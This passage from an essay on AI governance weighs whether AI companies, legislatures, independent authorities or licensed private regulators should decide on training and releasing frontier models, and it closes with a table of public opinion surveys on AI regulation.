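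AI companies usually defend themselves on the first of these points. When Amodei argues that a careful company should lead the field, he is saying that it would pursue better ends than its rivals. Publishing a constitution or a safety framework improves the procedure somewhat, although the company can still rewrite the document when it likes. Neither better ends nor a better procedure gives the company authority, which depends on who is entitled to decide. A family could object to a stranger taking over its finances even if the stranger managed them well. Lazar's test fits rules about how a chatbot treats its users better than it fits a decision to train a model, which may harm people who never dealt with the system, though those people have consented even less than the users have.

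A legislature has the best claim to authority because voters choose its members and can remove them. Each adult has one vote, whereas a boycott gives more influence to people who spend more, and a staff letter gives more to a few thousand engineers. Only a law can bind every company in a country, including those that would otherwise overtake a more careful competitor.

These advantages are smaller in practice. Between elections, lobbying gives companies more influence than ordinary citizens have. Congress also answers only to Americans, while American AI models affect people everywhere. A treaty could give other countries a say, though a weaker one than a vote.

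There are also serious arguments against leaving the decision to legislatures. They are slow, as the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI show. Most of their members know little about the technology, and by the time they understood one model, companies would have released several more. But a legislature can still set general rules early. The Bundestag voted on nuclear power before any plant was running and left the technical judgments to licensing officials. A legislature could likewise require approval for the most powerful models and specify the grounds for refusing it.

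The danger of giving the state too much control is harder to address. An official who can block a model can also favour companies that support the government, or demand a version useful for watching the government's opponents. The military dispute of 2026 showed that a company's refusal can occasionally protect citizens from their own government. Beck's fear of centralised politics seems more justified here than his fear of bureaucracy.

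The best protection is probably to divide the power. The legislature would set the rule, an independent authority would apply it, and courts would hear appeals from companies and from people who felt endangered. The system would still need journalists and protected employees to find out whether the companies or the officials were lying. It combines parliamentary control with differential politics, which Beck had left room for. It would be slower than leaving the companies alone, and it could fail if the president controlled the authority, but people affected by a decision would have somebody they could remove.

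### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a way to get expertise without giving up public control. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these firms as its regulator. The firm would write detailed rules, inspect the company and enforce compliance. Officials would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

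Competition should encourage the private regulators to invent better and cheaper tests, and they could pay enough to attract people who would otherwise join an AI company. The plan also goes further than the Illinois audits, which test a company against its own framework, because the government sets the goal.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to prevent it. But officials would then need to know enough to recognise a bad regulator, and private regulators were proposed because governments lack that knowledge. Officials would also need results to measure, such as the number of car accidents. If the risk is a rare catastrophe, they can't wait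 for a few to happen to find out which regulator was too lenient.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han tested the idea in 2023 with a game theory model. They warn that a government could easily pay the regulators in the wrong way. If it paid them only for catching unsafe companies, the companies would learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would have little reason to improve their methods. Bova and his colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found, which assumes that someone eventually discovers what they missed.

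A California bill, SB 813, took up a related idea in 2025 but stalled in the state senate. State-approved private bodies would have certified AI companies, giving them some protection against lawsuits. That protection is risky if the certifiers are lenient, because it also weakens the courts, one of the few outside checks that have made an AI company change its product.

### Whom does the public want to decide?

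Several surveys have asked people about control over AI, though those in the table all predate the incidents of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans, as did Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed people in Britain.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Are you more concerned that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
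| Pew, August 2024 | Same | How confident are you that the government will regulate AI effectively? | Not too much or no confidence 62% |
| Pew, August 2024 | Same | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Not too much or no confidence 59% |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | How important is it that the government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product? | Important 88% |
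| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or should it put speed first? | Keep the rules 80%, speed first 9% |

The questions are paraphrased here, and their exact wording affects how people answer. Few people will say a regulator should be unable to stop a seriously harmful product. Gallup's question is more informative because it includes a tradeoff, but it also covers data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

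Pew's results are the most awkward for anyone who wants to rely on public opinion, because most Americans feared that the government would regulate too little and most also doubted that it would regulate well. They trusted the companies about as little. None of these surveys asked whether a legislature, an independent agency or the president should have the final say, which is the question that the restrictions on Fable 5 raised. But they suggest that few people have knowingly agreed to leave the decision to the companies.
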